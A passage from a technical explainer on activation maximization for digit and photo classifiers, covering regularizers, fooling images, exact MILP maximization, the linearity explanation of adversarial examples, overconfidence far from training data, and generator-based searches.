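The 2009 procedure finds the maximizing image quickly. It starts from (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which has a norm of 1 and a logit of −0.75. One step of 0.1 leads to (0.7, 0.4, 0.55, 0.2), and rescaling this image to norm 1 gives a logit of 0.68. The next three rounds raise the logit to 1.86, 2.67 and 3.16, and it then levels off towards 3.77.

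If the pixels must instead stay between 0 and 1, the best image is (1, 0, 1, 0), with a logit of 2.5. The third pixel has full ink although its weight is only a quarter of the first pixel's. The second and fourth pixels are blank, although ink at the fourth would lower the logit three times as much. The norm-constrained image keeps these differences, which may partly explain why Erhan and colleagues got worse pictures with pixel bounds.

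The logits 3.77 and 2.5 are not directly comparable because the images have different norms. The image (1, 0, 1, 0) has a norm of 1.41, and at that norm the best image without pixel bounds has a logit of 5.34. Whether a logit is high therefore depends on which images the search was allowed to use.

Simonyan and colleagues' penalty is a softer limit. Maximizing $w \cdot x - \lambda \lVert x \rVert^2$ gives $x = w / (2\lambda)$, which has the same pattern as the norm-constrained image, with $\lambda$ setting its size. With $\lambda = 1$, the image is (1, −0.5, 0.25, −1.5) and the logit is 7.1. Adding the pixel bounds to this penalty gives (1, 0, 0.25, 0), with a logit of 2.1. The third pixel is grey again because its weight is small, so raising it above 0.25 would add more to the penalty than to the logit.

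### Two pixels and a hidden layer

With a hidden layer, the result can depend on the starting image, as in the earlier two-pixel example. A similar logit, again with pixels between 0 and 1, shows how much several starts help:

$$z = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1).$$

A search that starts with more ink in the first pixel ends at the local maximum (1, 0), where the logit is 2, while a search that starts with more ink in the second pixel ends at (0, 1), where the logit is only 1.

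Half of all uniform random starts lead to the worse image, so the chance that nine starts all miss the better one is 1 in 512. Several starts are therefore worth running, as long as the investigator keeps the best result or looks at them all. Erhan and colleagues also mention averaging the results when different starts disagree. Here the average of the two maxima is (0.5, 0.5), an image with a logit of 0.

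A start can also fail completely. For example, the target could be the output of a single hidden unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1.5)$, which has its maximum of 0.5 at the image (1, 1). If the two pixels add up to less than 1.5, the unit is off and a small change to either pixel leaves it off, so the gradient is exactly zero. A blank start therefore never moves, and neither do seven out of eight uniform random starts. Nine uniform random starts all fail about 30% of the time.

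For a hidden unit, the remedy is to maximize the sum that enters the ReLU, as Erhan and colleagues did with their sigmoid units. This sum has a gradient of (1, 1) everywhere, so the search reaches (1, 1) from any starting point. A digit's logit has no ReLU of its own, but the hidden units beneath it do. In a network with 128 hidden units, some will almost always be on, so the gradient is unlikely to be zero. Units that are off contribute nothing to the gradient, so they don't affect the search until other changes to the image happen to switch them on.

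### Regularizers

A limit on the norm controls how much ink the image has but not where the ink goes. Researchers who worked with photographs found that gradient ascent tends to produce extreme pixel values and fine, repetitive patterns, and they added further steps to suppress these. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, wrote the update in a form that allows for almost any such step:

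$$x \leftarrow r\!\left(x + \eta\, \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x}\right),$$

where $r$ is an operation that makes the image slightly more regular. This is more flexible than subtracting a penalty, because $r$ does not have to be the gradient of anything.

They tried four operations on a large network trained on photographs:

- **Decay** multiplies every pixel by a number slightly below 1, which stops a few extreme pixels from dominating.
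- **Blur** averages each pixel with its neighbours and so removes fine patterns. Many small blurs add up to one large blur, so the program can save time by blurring only every few steps.
- **Clipping small values** sets the faintest pixels to zero. Nearly every pixel has some gradient, so without this step the whole image fills up with faint marks that each help a little.
- **Clipping small contributions** sets to zero the pixels that matter least to the target. Testing each pixel separately would take one forward pass per pixel, so Yosinski and colleagues estimate its contribution as the pixel value multiplied by its gradient and ignore the sign.

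In the four-pixel classifier, this estimate is exact. At the norm-constrained image the contributions are 1.06, 0.26, 0.07 and 2.38, which add up to the logit of 3.77. Clipping the third pixel would lower the logit by only 0.07.

Decay is equivalent to Simonyan and colleagues' penalty. The gradient of $\lambda \lVert x \rVert^2$ is $2\lambda x$, so a step of size $\eta$ against it multiplies the image by $1 - 2\eta\lambda$. Nguyen and colleagues explain that decay also amounts to a very crude image prior, in which pixel values follow a bell curve around zero. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014) points out that when the amounts of decay and blur are fixed independently of the step size, a lower step size increases their relative effect, because each step adds less to the image while they remove as much as before. A reported step size is therefore hard to interpret without the regularizer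 settings.

Yosinski and colleagues found that each operation helped somewhat alone and that combinations worked better. Too much decay made the search fail, and too much clipping made the images harder to read. They generated images with 300 random combinations of settings and chose four:

| Decay per step | Blur width | Steps between blurs | Small values clipped (%) | Small contributions clipped (%) | Typical look |
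|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 4 | 50 | 0 | a few important regions |
| 0.3 | no blur | no blur | 20 | 0 | fine detail |
| 0.0001 | 1.0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | smooth shapes |
| 0 | 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 90 | sparse marks |

They considered the third combination the best and used it for most of their pictures. With all four images side by side, they could guess the class in nearly every case. However, they had picked the settings because the results looked recognizable, and they also picked which images to print. The pictures show that recognizable images with high activations exist, but not that the network responds most strongly to such images. All four images come from the same unit in the same network, and the differences in smoothness and sparseness come entirely from the regularizers.

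These settings also don't transfer directly to digits. The photographs were 227 pixels wide, so a one-pixel blur is about eight times as large relative to an MNIST image and can noticeably soften a pen stroke only a few pixels wide.

Yosinski and colleagues offer a tentative explanation for the fine patterns. In their type of network, first-layer filters for coarse edges respond far more strongly to photographs than filters for fine edges. The five coarsest averaged an activation of 90, compared with 5.4 for the five finest. If the second layer uses both kinds of information, it probably needs larger weights for the fine filters to compensate. The backward pass multiplies by these weights, so the gradient contains too much fine detail. The explanation depends on the statistics of photographs and on first-layer edge filters, so it may not apply to a small digit network whose hidden units each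 see the whole image.

Total variation is a penalty that has a similar effect to blurring. It adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. For a grey image with pixel values $x_{i,j}$ in row $i$ and column $j$, the version in Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, becomes

$$TV(x) = \sum_{i,j} \sqrt{(x_{i+1,j} - x_{i,j})^2 + (x_{i,j+1} - x_{i,j})^2}.$$

One pixel of full ink on a blank background has a total variation of 3.41. Four such pixels scattered across the image have a total variation of 13.66, but four in a square block have only 7.41. Both arrangements have the same norm, so a norm penalty is the same for a speckled image as for a solid stroke with the same ink, while a total variation penalty is lower for the stroke.

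Random shifts, or jitter, work less directly. If the program moves the image a pixel or two in a random direction before each forward pass, a pattern survives only if it raises the logit in several positions. For a classifier with no hidden layer, the logit averaged over all the shifts equals the logit that a blurred copy of the weights would give the unshifted image, so one positive weight among negative neighbours no longer attracts ink. Flovik uses a jitter of 8 pixels on images 224 pixels wide, but MNIST digits usually have only about four blank pixels on each side, so a shift of 8 could push part of the digit out of the image.

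### The same recipe in the 2020s

The procedure can work without a penalty on small MNIST networks. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) optimizes the pixels directly for 100 steps with random jitter and scaling, using Adam, a standard optimizer that adapts the step size for each pixel. The targets are groups of hidden units instead of digit logits, and the experiment compares groups found by a clustering method with random groups of the same size.

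The objective in that experiment adds up the absolute values of the sums entering the units. This avoids the zero gradients of the ReLU, but a unit with a strongly negative sum, whose output is zero, counts as much as one with a strongly positive sum. The resulting image may therefore contain patterns that switch units in the group off.

Papers from 2025 still use the update rule from 2009. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) defines the method as gradient ascent on a unit's activation with a fixed step size. Miao and Matveev (2025), in *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models*, add a total variation penalty and set the step sizes for both the activation and the penalty to 0.1. Their networks classify small colour photographs into ten classes. Miao and Matveev recognize airplane wings, deer antlers and cat ears in the images generated for one network.

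They also start a search from a photograph of a deer without large antlers. Maximizing "deer" adds antlers, but the result otherwise looks much like the one for "horse". They suggest that the network may confuse deer without antlers with horses. This is a reasonable guess, and they could have tested it by measuring how often the network misclassifies photographs of such deer.

Flovik's procedure for a photograph classifier uses nearly the full recipe above. The search starts from random noise, pads, shifts, rescales and rotates the image at each step, subtracts a norm penalty and a total variation penalty, and follows the gradient for a fixed number of steps. The main change is the target, a feature that a second, smaller network has extracted from the classifier's hidden activations. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* keeps the logit as a target and runs 1,000 steps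 with random transformations. Instead of adjusting pixels directly, it describes the image as a sum of waves and adjusts the strength and position of each wave, so a single change affects the whole image. An inverse Fourier transform turns the waves back into pixels before each forward pass.

*Probing the Probes* (2025) maximizes how closely a layer's activations match a direction that represents a concept, such as "boat" or "cat". It also starts from random images and randomly transforms them after each step, because plain gradient ascent often produces fine-grained artifacts like those in adversarial examples.

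## From 2014: why the maximizing image usually does not look like a digit

The standard procedure searches for an image with a high score but does nothing to make the image look like a digit. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune used a classifier that got only 0.94% of test digits wrong, yet it gave at least 99.99% confidence to images in which nobody would see a digit. They had hoped for recognizable pictures, and they called these images "fooling images".

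### Fooling images on MNIST

The classifier was a version of LeNet, a small convolutional network, with ReLUs. To find images for it, they used an evolutionary algorithm, which needs no gradient:

1. Start with images in which every pixel has a random grey value.
2. Pick one image and alter it at random. Each pixel has a 10% chance of changing.
3. Run the altered image through the network to get its ten probabilities.
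4. For each digit, keep the altered image if its probability beats that of the best image so far.
5. Go back to step 2.

In fewer than 50 generations, every run found, for each digit, an image that the classifier labeled as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence. The images looked like television static.

Changing pixels one by one was unlikely to produce smoother images, so the researchers also tried a second image encoding. A small network computes each pixel's grey value from its coordinates, and evolution changes this network instead of the pixels. Because the network's units compute functions such as sines and bell curves, the images tend to have symmetry and repeated shapes. Visitors to a website had already bred recognizable pictures with this encoding by picking the ones they liked. On MNIST it produced strokes and bars but still no digits, and the classifier's median confidence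 after 200 generations was again 99.99%.

The bars were related to the digit's shape. Images for "1" tended to have vertical bars, and images for "2" tended to have a horizontal bar in the lower half, where a handwritten 2 has its base. *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* shows the same tendencies in 50 separate runs, and similar patterns for 3 and 8, which share strokes.

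To see whether the images depended on one particular network, they evolved 300 images on each of two LeNets that differed only in their random starting weights, then tested each network on the other's images. On average, the other network gave the same label to 46.0% of them, compared with about 10% expected from guessing among ten digits. For 27.3% of the images, both networks gave the same label with at least 99% confidence. The two networks had therefore learned some of the same cues, presumably from the data they shared. But the other network labeled more than half of the images differently, so a single maximizing image may mostly reflect chance features of one network's training.

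These MNIST images don't fully show what activation maximization does, because an evolutionary search produced them by maximizing the probability rather than the logit. An image reaches 99.99% once the target digit's logit exceeds the logarithm of the sum of the other logits' exponentials by about 9.2. After that, the probability can barely rise, while a search for the largest logit would continue. The paper used gradient ascent only on a network trained on photographs, again to maximize the probability. Those images also reached 99.99% and were mostly unrecognizable.

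In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018), Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf ran a gradient search on a LeNet digit classifier with a test error of 0.51%. They started from blurred noise, on which the network's highest class probability averaged 0.463, and followed the gradient for 200 steps while keeping every pixel within 0.3 of its starting value. That average rose to 1.000, and they saw nothing like an MNIST digit in the images. However, the search had little chance of reaching a clean digit, because the 0.3 limit prevents a mid-grey pixel from becoming blank or full ink. The experiment shows that there is a confidently classified non-digit close to almost any noise image, but not where a search without the limit would end.

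Later work has produced similar images by other methods. Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Network Inversion for Generating Confidently Classified Counterfeits*, trained a second network to generate images that a fixed MNIST classifier would label with near certainty. The generator learned from the classifier's outputs rather than from real digits, and its images look quite unlike the training data. The paper shows examples with confidence values but does not measure how much the images differ from digits.

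*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) starts from real images, including MNIST digits, and alters them heavily while keeping the classifier's original, correct answer. On small colour photographs, an independent recognizer's accuracy fell to about 49% while the classifier's stayed at 100%. A pilot with five people was consistent with this. Detectors that rely on the classifier's confidence caught none of the altered images.

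### Provably optimal images

Gradient ascent can stop at a local maximum, and evolutionary search can miss good images too. If the true maximum looked like a digit, the noise would only mean that the search was poor. For a very small network, researchers can check what the true maximum looks like.

Fischetti and Jo (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, rewrote the network as a set of linear conditions plus on-off switches, a form that standard optimization software can solve exactly. The difficulty is the ReLU, which is not linear. Let $a$ be the sum that enters a unit and $h$ the unit's output. They split the sum into a positive and a negative part:

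$$a = h - s, \qquad h \ge 0, \qquad s \ge 0.$$

This isn't enough on its own. If $a = 2$, the correct answer is $h = 2$ and $s = 0$, but $h = 3$ and $s = 1$ also satisfy the conditions. So they add a switch $q$ that can only be 0 or 1:

$$q = 1 \Rightarrow h = 0, \qquad q = 0 \Rightarrow s = 0.$$

With $a = 2$, setting $q = 1$ would require $-s = 2$, which is impossible, so the switch must be 0 and $h = 2$. With $a = -2$, the switch must be 1 and the output is 0, as in a ReLU.

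The software then works through the switch settings in groups. For each group, it calculates an upper limit on the score and drops the group if this limit is below the best score found so far. Once no groups remain, the best image found must be a global maximum. In the earlier two-pixel network with $z = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$, the score cannot exceed 2 with only the first unit on, or 1 with only the second unit on. The method returns (1, 0) every time, whereas gradient ascent reached the worse image from half of all random starts.

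Fischetti and Jo's digit network had three hidden layers of eight units each and classified 93.04% of test digits correctly. Each of the 24 units can be on or off, which gives about 16.8 million combinations, but the software found the best image for each unit within a second. They printed several of these images for hidden units and could see no pattern in them. A preliminary gradient search had often failed to find any image with an activation above zero.

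So a poor search does not explain why this network's images look like noise. It is less clear whether the same holds for better classifiers, because this network misreads 7% of digits and everything it computes about an image passes through only eight weighted sums. The printed images also maximize hidden units, and there was little reason to expect those images to look like whole digits. The search quickly becomes too slow for larger networks. With hidden layers of 50, 50, 50, 20, 8 and 8 units, a related problem (finding the smallest change that makes the network misread a digit) took an hour or more.

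Exact maximization under pixel bounds also favours speckle for a geometric reason. Once each hidden unit's switch is set, the score is a linear function of the 784 pixels, and the hidden units add at most 24 linear conditions. There is always a solution at a corner of the permitted region, where at least 784 conditions hold with equality. At most 24 of these come from the hidden units, so at least 760 pixels are exactly 0 or 1. Even a pixel in the empty margin with a tiny leftover weight gets full ink or none. A search that stops early leaves unimportant pixels near their starting values, so a better search can make the picture worse.

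In *Model-based feature selection for neural networks*, Zhao, Tsay and Kronqvist (2023) applied the same kind of program to the logits of digits. They allowed ink in only a fixed number of pixels, such as 10, 20 or 50. Their networks had two hidden layers of 10 or 20 units and classified about 94% and 96% of digits correctly, respectively. For "0" and "1", they judged the image with 20 inked pixels more recognizable than the one with 10.

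The budget probably helps because it makes the size of each pixel's effect matter again. In a classifier with no hidden layer, a budget of ten pixels puts ink on the ten pixels with the largest positive weights, while a budget of 784 puts ink on every pixel with a positive weight, however small. The pictures are therefore unlikely to keep improving as the budget grows.

Zhao and colleagues wanted to know which pixels are enough for a classifier, so they trained new networks on only the pixels their method selected. With 50 pixels and two hidden layers of 20 units, the new network reached 80.5% accuracy, compared with 81.3% when they used the 50 pixels with the most ink on average. Their method reached 86.6% after they forced the selected pixels to spread evenly over the four quarters of the image. Without that condition, the positions that maximize the logits were no more useful for telling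 digits apart than the pixels with the most ink.

### Small weights over 784 pixels

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, blame the networks for being too close to linear. Their argument starts from a single weighted sum $w \cdot x$ over $n$ pixels. If every pixel changes by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the sum, the total change is

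$$\varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \varepsilon\, m\, n,$$

where $m$ is the average size of a weight. The change to each pixel stays small, but the total grows with the number of pixels.

If 784 weights all have size 0.05 and each pixel changes by $\varepsilon = 0.25$ in the direction given by the gradient, the weighted sum rises by $0.25 \times 0.05 \times 784 = 9.8$. If this sum is the logit of one class and the other logits do not change, the odds of that class increase by a factor of about 18,000. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and their typical effect is only $0.25 \times 0.05 \times \sqrt{784} = 0.35$, which is 28 times smaller.

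The same arithmetic shows why speckle scores higher than a digit. Suppose half of these weights are positive. Full ink on all 392 of those pixels gives a sum of 19.6. A pen stroke that covers 100 pixels gives only 5, even if all of their weights are positive. To match the speckle, the stroke pixels would need weights about four times as large as the rest, and even then, adding the speckle to the stroke would raise the score.

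The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives a formula for the smallest change that turns a linear score into its negative when every pixel moves by the same amount, up or down. That amount is $2|w \cdot x|$ divided by the sum of the absolute values of the weights. For the weights above, the sum is 39.2, so a change of about 0.2 per pixel is enough to turn a score of 4 into −4.

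Goodfellow and colleagues tested the argument on a classifier with no hidden layer that separates 3s from 7s with an error of 1.6%. They printed the sign of each weight as an image, which has no visible connection to a 3 or a 7. With the signs converted to ink or no ink, this is the maximizing image under pixel bounds. The picture is therefore unreadable even though the classifier is good and the maximum is exact. Shifting every pixel of the test digits by 0.25 according to these signs raised the error to 99%.

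For networks with hidden layers, the argument is less direct. ReLU units are linear except where they switch on or off, and designers choose them partly because this linearity makes training easy. Goodfellow and colleagues took a handwritten 4 and moved it step by step along such a direction, in a network of maxout units (each outputs the largest of several weighted sums). The ten logits followed nearly straight lines with a few bends, and the predictions became more extreme the further the image moved.

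They also found that separately trained models make similar mistakes. A classifier with no hidden layer often misclassified digits they had altered to fool a maxout network. When both models got an image wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. This supports the idea that a deep network behaves partly like a linear classifier, and may explain why some images made to fool one model also fool another.

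If the linear view is right, finding images that fool a network should take little effort. Goodfellow and colleagues drew 10,000 images of pure noise, with each pixel from a bell curve around zero, and counted how often a classifier gave any digit a probability above 0.5:

| Classifier | Noise images above 0.5 (%) | Average confidence on those images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maxout network with softmax | 98.35 | 92.8 |
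| Maxout network with ten separate sigmoids | 68 | 87.9 |
| No hidden layer, softmax | 59.8 | 70.8 |
| Radial basis function network | 0 | none |

They concluded that evolution was "overkill". Their result does not justify the same conclusion for ordinary images, because about two thirds of the pixel values in this noise lie outside the range from 0 to 1, and a linear score grows with the size of its input. The blurred noise that Hein and colleagues used stays within that range, and the average confidence on it was below one half until they searched for images that raised it. The two experiments used different networks as well as different noise, so the comparison is rough.

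Random noise also gives no control over which digit the network reports. For the maxout network with a softmax, 45.3% of the confident errors were classified as 5s and none as 8s. To get a particular class, Goodfellow and colleagues suggest moving the noise one step along the gradient of that class's probability, and drawing new noise if that fails. On small colour photographs, one attempt succeeded 75.3% of the time on average.

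Goodfellow and colleagues think that the rich shapes in the evolved images come from the encoding and aren't needed to fool a network. The static supports this view, because it reaches the same confidence without any shapes. But the same encoding produced the images for all ten digits, so it can't explain why vertical bars appeared for "1" and a low horizontal bar for "2". The encoding probably supplied bars in general, and the network determined their positions.

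### What the training objective leaves open

A linear network could still have learned to give low scores to static if training had demanded it. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* puts most of the blame on the fact that it doesn't. Training teaches a classifier $p(k \mid x)$, the probability of digit $k$ given the image, and not $p(x)$, the probability that such an image occurs at all. Bayes' rule connects the two, in the same way as for a hidden unit:

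$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid k)\, p(k)}{p(x)}, \qquad p(x) = \sum_{m=0}^{9} p(x \mid m)\, p(m).$$

Suppose all ten digits are equally common. Some image of static has a probability of $10^{-300}$ among 3s and $10^{-305}$ among each of the other digits. No one will ever come across it. Yet the probability of "3" given this image is

$$\frac{10^{-300}}{10^{-300} + 9 \times 10^{-305}} \approx 0.9999.$$

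Dividing by $p(x)$ cancels out how rare the image is, leaving only the comparison between digits. Even a classifier with perfectly correct probabilities would assign 99.99% probability to one digit here. High confidence on an unrecognizable image is therefore not necessarily a mistake if we assume the image must be a digit and ask which one.

A real network hasn't learned such tiny probabilities. Its loss is an average over the training images, which don't include static, so two networks can give the same outputs for every handwritten digit and completely different outputs for other images. A network extrapolates from digits to static, and the near-linear behaviour helps determine the result.

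The logit is even less constrained than the probability, because adding the same amount to all ten logits doesn't change the softmax output. Two classifiers can therefore make identical predictions but have different maximizing images for the same logit. For example, suppose we add 5 times the ink in the top-left pixel to every logit. The loss, the test error and every prediction stay the same. But the image that maximizes any digit's logit will now have full ink in that pixel, unless ink there already lowered that logit by 5 or more per unit.

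Training does little to remove a part shared by all ten logits, because the derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits always add up to zero. Under plain gradient descent without weight decay, the ten output weights attached to a hidden unit therefore keep their average from random initialization. These averages contribute the same component to every logit, and a search for the largest logit will increase it. This component cancels when the search maximizes the log-probability instead, but that objective still leaves out $p(x)$.

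*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* suggests that a model which also represents $p(x)$ might be harder to fool, because a low $p(x)$ would expose the image. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a generative digit model with an error of 0.88%. Changing each pixel by up to 0.25 in the worst direction raised the error to 97.5%, so learning to model images was not enough to make its classifications robust. But they checked only which digit the model chose, not whether $p(x)$ dropped, which leaves the original suggestion open. Hein and colleagues are sceptical of it because other researchers had found that generative models can assign high probability to images quite unlike their training data.

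### Near-certainty far from the training data

Hein and colleagues proved a more specific result about ReLU networks. Take almost any image $x$ and multiply all its pixels by a growing number $\alpha$. The probability of some digit then approaches 1. The proof has four steps:

1. Each combination of hidden units that are on or off defines a region of input space in which every logit is a linear function plus a constant. There are finitely many regions.
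2. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one cannot come back to it. As $\alpha$ grows, $\alpha x$ must eventually enter a last region and stay there.
3. In that region, each logit has the form $z_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\, (v_k \cdot x) + a_k$, where $v_k$ and $a_k$ no longer change.
4. Unless two digits tie for the largest $v_k \cdot x$, one logit rises faster than all the others. Its lead grows without limit, and the softmax probability goes to 1.

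With two classes and a lead of $0.5\alpha - 2$, the probability is 0.5 at $\alpha = 4$, 0.95 at $\alpha = 10$ and 0.9997 at $\alpha = 20$. The theorem requires that no two digits have identical vectors $v_k$ in a region, which is almost certainly true of a normally trained network.

Radial basis function networks, by contrast, lose confidence far from the training images. Their logits are sums of terms like $\exp(-\gamma \lVert x - x_l \rVert^2)$, where $x_l$ is a stored training image. Far from every stored image, all the terms approach zero, so the ten logits become nearly equal and each digit gets a probability of about 0.1. This is consistent with their 0% in the noise test. The drawback is low confidence on ordinary digits too. The simple version that Goodfellow and colleagues used averaged only 60.6% confidence on clean test images, and attempts to train deeper versions went badly.

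The theorem puts no limit on pixel values, while real images have pixels between 0 and 1. If the brightest pixel of an image is 0.8, multiplying the image by $\alpha$ takes it out of this range once $\alpha$ exceeds 1.25, and the theorem does not guarantee high confidence before then. The theorem explains why an unrestricted search reaches enormous pixel values, but it does not explain the fooling images on MNIST, all of which had valid pixels.

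In practice, limiting pixel values to the range from 0 to 1 did little to prevent high confidence. Hein and colleagues multiplied uniform noise images by increasing values of $\alpha$ until their ordinary MNIST network reached 99.9% confidence. The median $\alpha$ needed was just 1.5. They then clipped the enlarged images back to the allowed range, and the network still had over 95% confidence on 98.7% of them. The theorem does not cover the clipped images, because clipping bends the straight line that the proof relies on, so this last result is an experimental finding about one network.

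### Attempts to train the effect away

If training doesn't cover static, the obvious remedy is to add static to the training set, as Bromley and Denker did with "rubbish" in 1993. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune gave their LeNet an eleventh class for fooling images. They filled it with 6,000 images evolved with the smoother encoding, trained a new network and evolved new images to fool it. Then they added 1,000 of the new fooling images to the class and repeated the process until they had 15 networks.

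Retraining with fooling images as an extra class did not prevent new ones from evolving. The median confidence for the evolved images was 99.99% with the first network, 97.42% with the second and 99.15% with the fifteenth, although fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set by then. It dipped to 72.52% with the fourth network and 76.13% with the seventh, but recovered each time. *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* lists error rates on real digits between 0.83% and 1.01% throughout, so the extra class did little harm to ordinary classification. Each round of retraining seems to have blocked the fooling images already found but left many others that still worked.

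For a network trained on photographs, one round appeared to help a great deal, with the median confidence falling from 88.1% to 11.7%. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune suspected that evolved patterns are easier to distinguish from photographs than from digits. But when Gupta, Adami and Dolson repeated the experiment on the same type of network in *SPOOF* (2025), confidence fell only from 90.8% to 84.0%. The results may differ because they adjusted an existing network, whereas the earlier experiment trained a new one.

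Gupta and colleagues also introduced a simpler attack. It starts from a black image, changes one colour value of one random pixel at a time and keeps the change if the probability of the target class rises. On three networks that classify photographs, it reached median confidences of 97% to nearly 100% after altering less than 4% of the pixel values. After the networks were retrained on fooling images, the attack still reached the same confidence levels but needed up to three times as many attempts.

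Training on random noise has a similar weakness. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network until it made no errors on noise, but an image one gradient step away from noise still fooled it.

Hein and colleagues had more success. They left out the extra class and trained the network to spread its probability evenly over the ten digits when given noise. Half of each training batch consisted of blurred random images or blurred digits with shuffled pixels. In a stronger version, the program first searched within 0.3 per pixel of each noise image for the image that gave the highest confidence, then trained the network to be less confident on that image. The table gives the network's highest class probability, averaged over each kind of test image. With ten digits, this average cannot fall below 0.1.

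| Test images | Ordinary training | Trained on noise | Trained on worst-case noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.991 | 0.987 | 0.986 |
| Handwritten letters | 0.821 | 0.787 | 0.752 |
| Pictures of clothing | 0.654 | 0.373 | 0.239 |
| Grey photographs | 0.492 | 0.105 | 0.101 |
| Noise | 0.463 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise after a gradient search | 1.000 | 0.102 | 0.162 |
| Digits altered to cause errors | 0.999 | 0.987 | 0.854 |

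The test error rose slightly, from 0.51% to 0.74% with noise and 0.66% with worst-case noise. Confidence on letters stayed high, which is partly reasonable because some letters look just like digits.

The drop from 1.000 to 0.102 does not show that the problem is solved, because the test was easier than the one the 15 LeNets failed. Evolution could produce any image, while this search had to stay within 0.3 of the same kind of noise that the network had trained on. A gradient search can also fail because the confidence is flat around its starting point, even if the network is confident about images further away. On photographs of house numbers, training on plain noise left the confidence at 0.946 after the search, and only the worst-case version of the training brought it down to 0.101.

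Hein and colleagues also repeated the scaling test on the network trained on worst-case noise. The median multiplier needed for 99.9% confidence rose from 1.5 to $3.0 \times 10^{15}$, and after clipping, the network gave none of the images more than 95% confidence. With multipliers that large, however, clipping sets nearly every pixel to full ink, so for at least half of the images the test only measured the network's confidence on a completely filled square.

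## From 2016: two ways to obtain recognizable digits

Training a classifier to be unsure about noise removes some fooling images, but it does not make the best remaining image look like a 3. Researchers have obtained recognizable images in two other ways. Some leave the classifier unchanged and add an image prior, which keeps the search near realistic images. Others train a different kind of classifier, whose scores are harder to raise with speckle. A recognizable 3 is not the same evidence in both cases, because an image prior can supply the digit's shape.

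### Searching through an image generator

Blur and decay express only crude preferences, such as smooth over jagged. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, replaced them with a network that had learned to draw. This generator takes a list of numbers, its code, and outputs an image. The search adjusts the code instead of the pixels:

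1. Choose a starting code $u$ and let the generator draw the image $G(u)$.
2. Run the image through the classifier to get the logit $z_k$.
3. Propagate the gradient back through the classifier to the pixels, and then back through the generator to the code.
4. Move the code a small step in that direction, limit its size and go back to step 2.

Both networks stay fixed. The objective is

$$u^* = \arg\max_u \; \bigl( z_k(G(u)) - \lambda \lVert u \rVert \bigr),$$

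with $\lambda = 0.005$. The program also keeps each number in the code between zero and an upper limit taken from the codes of real photographs.

The chain rule shows what the generator does to the search. For the code number $u_m$,

$$\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial u_m} = \sum_i \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_i}\, \frac{\partial G_i}{\partial u_m}.$$

The classifier's pixel gradient still appears in this formula, but it affects the search only through changes the generator can make. The earlier four-pixel classifier, with weights (2, −1, 0.5, −3), has a best image under pixel bounds of (1, 0, 1, 0), with a logit of 2.5. Suppose a generator has a single code number $u$ between 0 and 1 and can only draw a stroke across the first two pixels, so $G(u) = (u, u, 0, 0)$. The logit is then $2u - u = u$, and the search ends at (1, 1, 0, 0) with a logit of 1. The second pixel is inked, even though this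 lowers the logit, because the generator cannot ink the first pixel without it.

Nguyen and colleagues worked with photographs rather than digits. Their generator had learned to rebuild photographs from the hidden activations of CaffeNet, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. It was trained to make each rebuilt image close to the original in both its pixels and its CaffeNet features, and hard for another network to tell from a real photograph. The maximizing images looked far more realistic than earlier ones, though the researchers judged this by eye and chose the settings that gave the best pictures. They found no correlation between how strongly a unit responded and how recognizable its image was, so the realism did not come from activating the units more strongly.

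They also tested whether the classifier or the generator determined what the pictures showed. They kept the generator and trained three new classifiers, each on 1,000 ordinary classes and 1,000 classes of altered photographs. The altered photographs were cut into quarters and reassembled in random order for the first classifier, had their colour channels swapped for the second, and were blurred for the third. The images for the altered classes showed cut-up objects, wrong colours and washed-out detail, while the images for the ordinary classes often looked normal. Since the generator was the same throughout, this is good evidence that the classifier influences the picture.

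Other results in the paper show the generator's influence. The pictures were best when the classifier was CaffeNet, whose features the generator had learned to invert, and worse for two networks with other designs. Nguyen and colleagues note that the greater depth of those networks could also explain the difference. They also trained a classifier on only a tenth of the photographs, which lowered its accuracy on new photographs from 57.4% to 20.2%. The images made from this classifier were worse but still recognizable, so a recognizable image does not imply a good classifier.

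Digits should be an easy case for this method because nearly all MNIST digits are upright, centred and similar in size. The researchers found that classes such as "school bus", where only 2% of the training photographs show the whole object in a standard view, tended to produce images of fragments or odd views. When they moved the standard views into a separate class, the images generated for that class showed whole buses.

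### One digit classifier and three searches

Montavon and colleagues made the comparison on MNIST. They took one classifier with three layers and searched for a maximizing image of each digit with three different objectives:

- **Class mean:** maximize $\log p_k(x) - \lambda \lVert x - \bar{x}_k \rVert^2$, where $\bar{x}_k$ is the average training image of digit $k$.
- **Density model:** maximize $\log p_k(x) + \log p(x)$, where a second model, trained on digits, estimates how probable an image is.
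- **Generator:** maximize $\log p_k(G(u)) - \lambda \lVert u - \bar{u}_k \rVert^2$, where $\bar{u}_k$ is the average code of digit $k$ and $G$ is a two-layer generator.

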